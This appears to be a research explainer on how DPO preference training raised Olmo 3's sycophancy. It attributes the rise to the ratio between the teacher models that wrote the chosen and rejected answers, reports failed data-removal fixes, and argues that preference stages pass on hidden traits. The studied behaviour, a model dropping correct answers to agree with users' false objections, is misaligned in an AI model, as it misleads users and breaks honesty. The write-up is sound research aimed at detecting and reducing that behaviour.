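The chosen answers rarely capitulate to the user, so they don't offer an obvious explanation. Only 4% of Olmo 3's preference data has more than one turn, and the team found just 11 examples in which the user corrects a fact. The team also had another language model, Sonnet 5, judge how far each answer agreed with the user. Agreement was about equally rare in chosen answers (5.9%) and rejected ones (6.4%). When exactly one answer endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time, so if anything, the visible content of the pairs discourages agreement with false claims.

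Blank and colleagues look instead at the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen delta answers, gives in to 13.6% of challenges, and Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, to 0.6%. At DPO's optimum only the ratio of the two models matters, and here it is about 22. That could explain how the student reached 38.1%, far above either teacher. The team tested the idea by training the Olmo SFT checkpoint on 15 pairs of teachers from the same family. The logarithm of the teachers' ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Six of the pairs show both how well the idea works and where it falls short:

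| Chosen model | Rejected model | Chosen model's rate | Rejected model's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 26.3% | 24.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | 44.9% | 26.3% | 13.8% |

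The OLMo 2 pairs help separate the effect of a teacher's sycophancy from that of its capability. In most of the pairs, the larger model is also more sycophantic, so a student might become sycophantic just by learning to behave like a more capable model. In OLMo 2 the smaller model gives in more often, and the student became more sycophantic when the smaller model's answers were chosen. The Llama pairs fit less well. The 3B and 1B models are almost equally sycophantic, yet the student's rate rose by more than nine points from the SFT checkpoint's 12.5%. The ratio of sycophancy rates is much larger between the 8B and 3B models, but that pair had little effect, so some other difference between the teachers must matter too.

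The ratio argument also covers only the best solution on the training prompts, and hardly any of those involve a user who objects to a correct answer. The tendency must therefore generalize from ordinary prompts to such conversations through the model's shared parameters. The experiments show that it does, but not what the student learns in the process. It may learn a broader habit of compliance, since several of the challenges include an instruction for the model to correct itself.

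Six other preference methods, including KTO and SimPO, also raised the rate, to between 32% and 45%, although one of them damaged the model so badly that it repeated its correct first answer only 55% of the time. As a control, the team ran more SFT on the chosen answers. This raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's, even though the learning rate was five times as high. In this experiment, the model picked up some of the trait by imitating the chosen answers, but less than it did from training that contrasted them with rejected ones.

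### Attempts to remove it

Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by deleting the preference pairs suspected of causing it, but removing as many as 60,000 didn't reduce it. Their method compares the model's internal activations before and after DPO and finds the pairs that push the model in the direction of that change. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior.

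A second method prompted the model to yield to social pressure and scored each pair by how much the prompt changed the likelihood of the pair's two answers. With Olmo's normal training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made a student no more sycophantic than 25,000 random ones, and removing the highest-scoring pairs didn't reduce sycophancy either. The method did find influential pairs in an older preference dataset without delta pairs, so it can work when some pairs contribute more to the trait than others.

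Using less data reduced sycophancy only by weakening the whole preference stage. The sycophancy rate was 14.3% with 10,000 delta pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000, and the model's ability to rank chosen answers above rejected ones improved in a similar pattern. Reversing the Qwen3 pairs nearly eliminated sycophancy but cut MMLU accuracy from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because many responses no longer contained a readable answer choice.

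The team recommends matching the two teachers' sycophancy rates or having a judge choose among answers from many models. Tülu 3's original data suggests the second option can work. But GPT-judged pairs still raised Olmo 3's sycophancy rate by almost nine points, perhaps because judges favor answers from capable models, which are often more sycophantic.

### Whatever separates chosen from rejected

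A preference stage seems to teach a model any systematic difference between chosen and rejected answers, intended or not. The best evidence comes from swapping the chosen and rejected labels while keeping the prompts and answers the same. This reversed the direction of change in political stances under DPO and in sycophancy with the Qwen3 teachers, so the difference between chosen and rejected answers must be causing the effect. The same principle explains how the same delta pairs could improve Olmo 3's math and also make it more sycophantic.

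The evidence that this holds for every trait and every algorithm is weaker. All the students had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the sycophancy test used only multiple-choice factual questions, so the models couldn't explain their answers. Students trained with PPO or SimPO sometimes barely changed, even when every preference pair differed in values. Imitation alone can also transmit hidden traits. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned small models on math and general-knowledge answers from a politically slanted teacher, the students picked up some of its slant.

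These results also make it harder to show that a preference dataset is neutral. Bhatia and colleagues found little difference in stance between UltraFeedback's chosen and rejected answers, but Olmo 3's data passed a similar check for agreement and still made the model more sycophantic. Reading the pairs can reveal an obvious slant, but to find a subtler one, developers would need to test the models that wrote the answers, and then test their own model before and after training on those answers.
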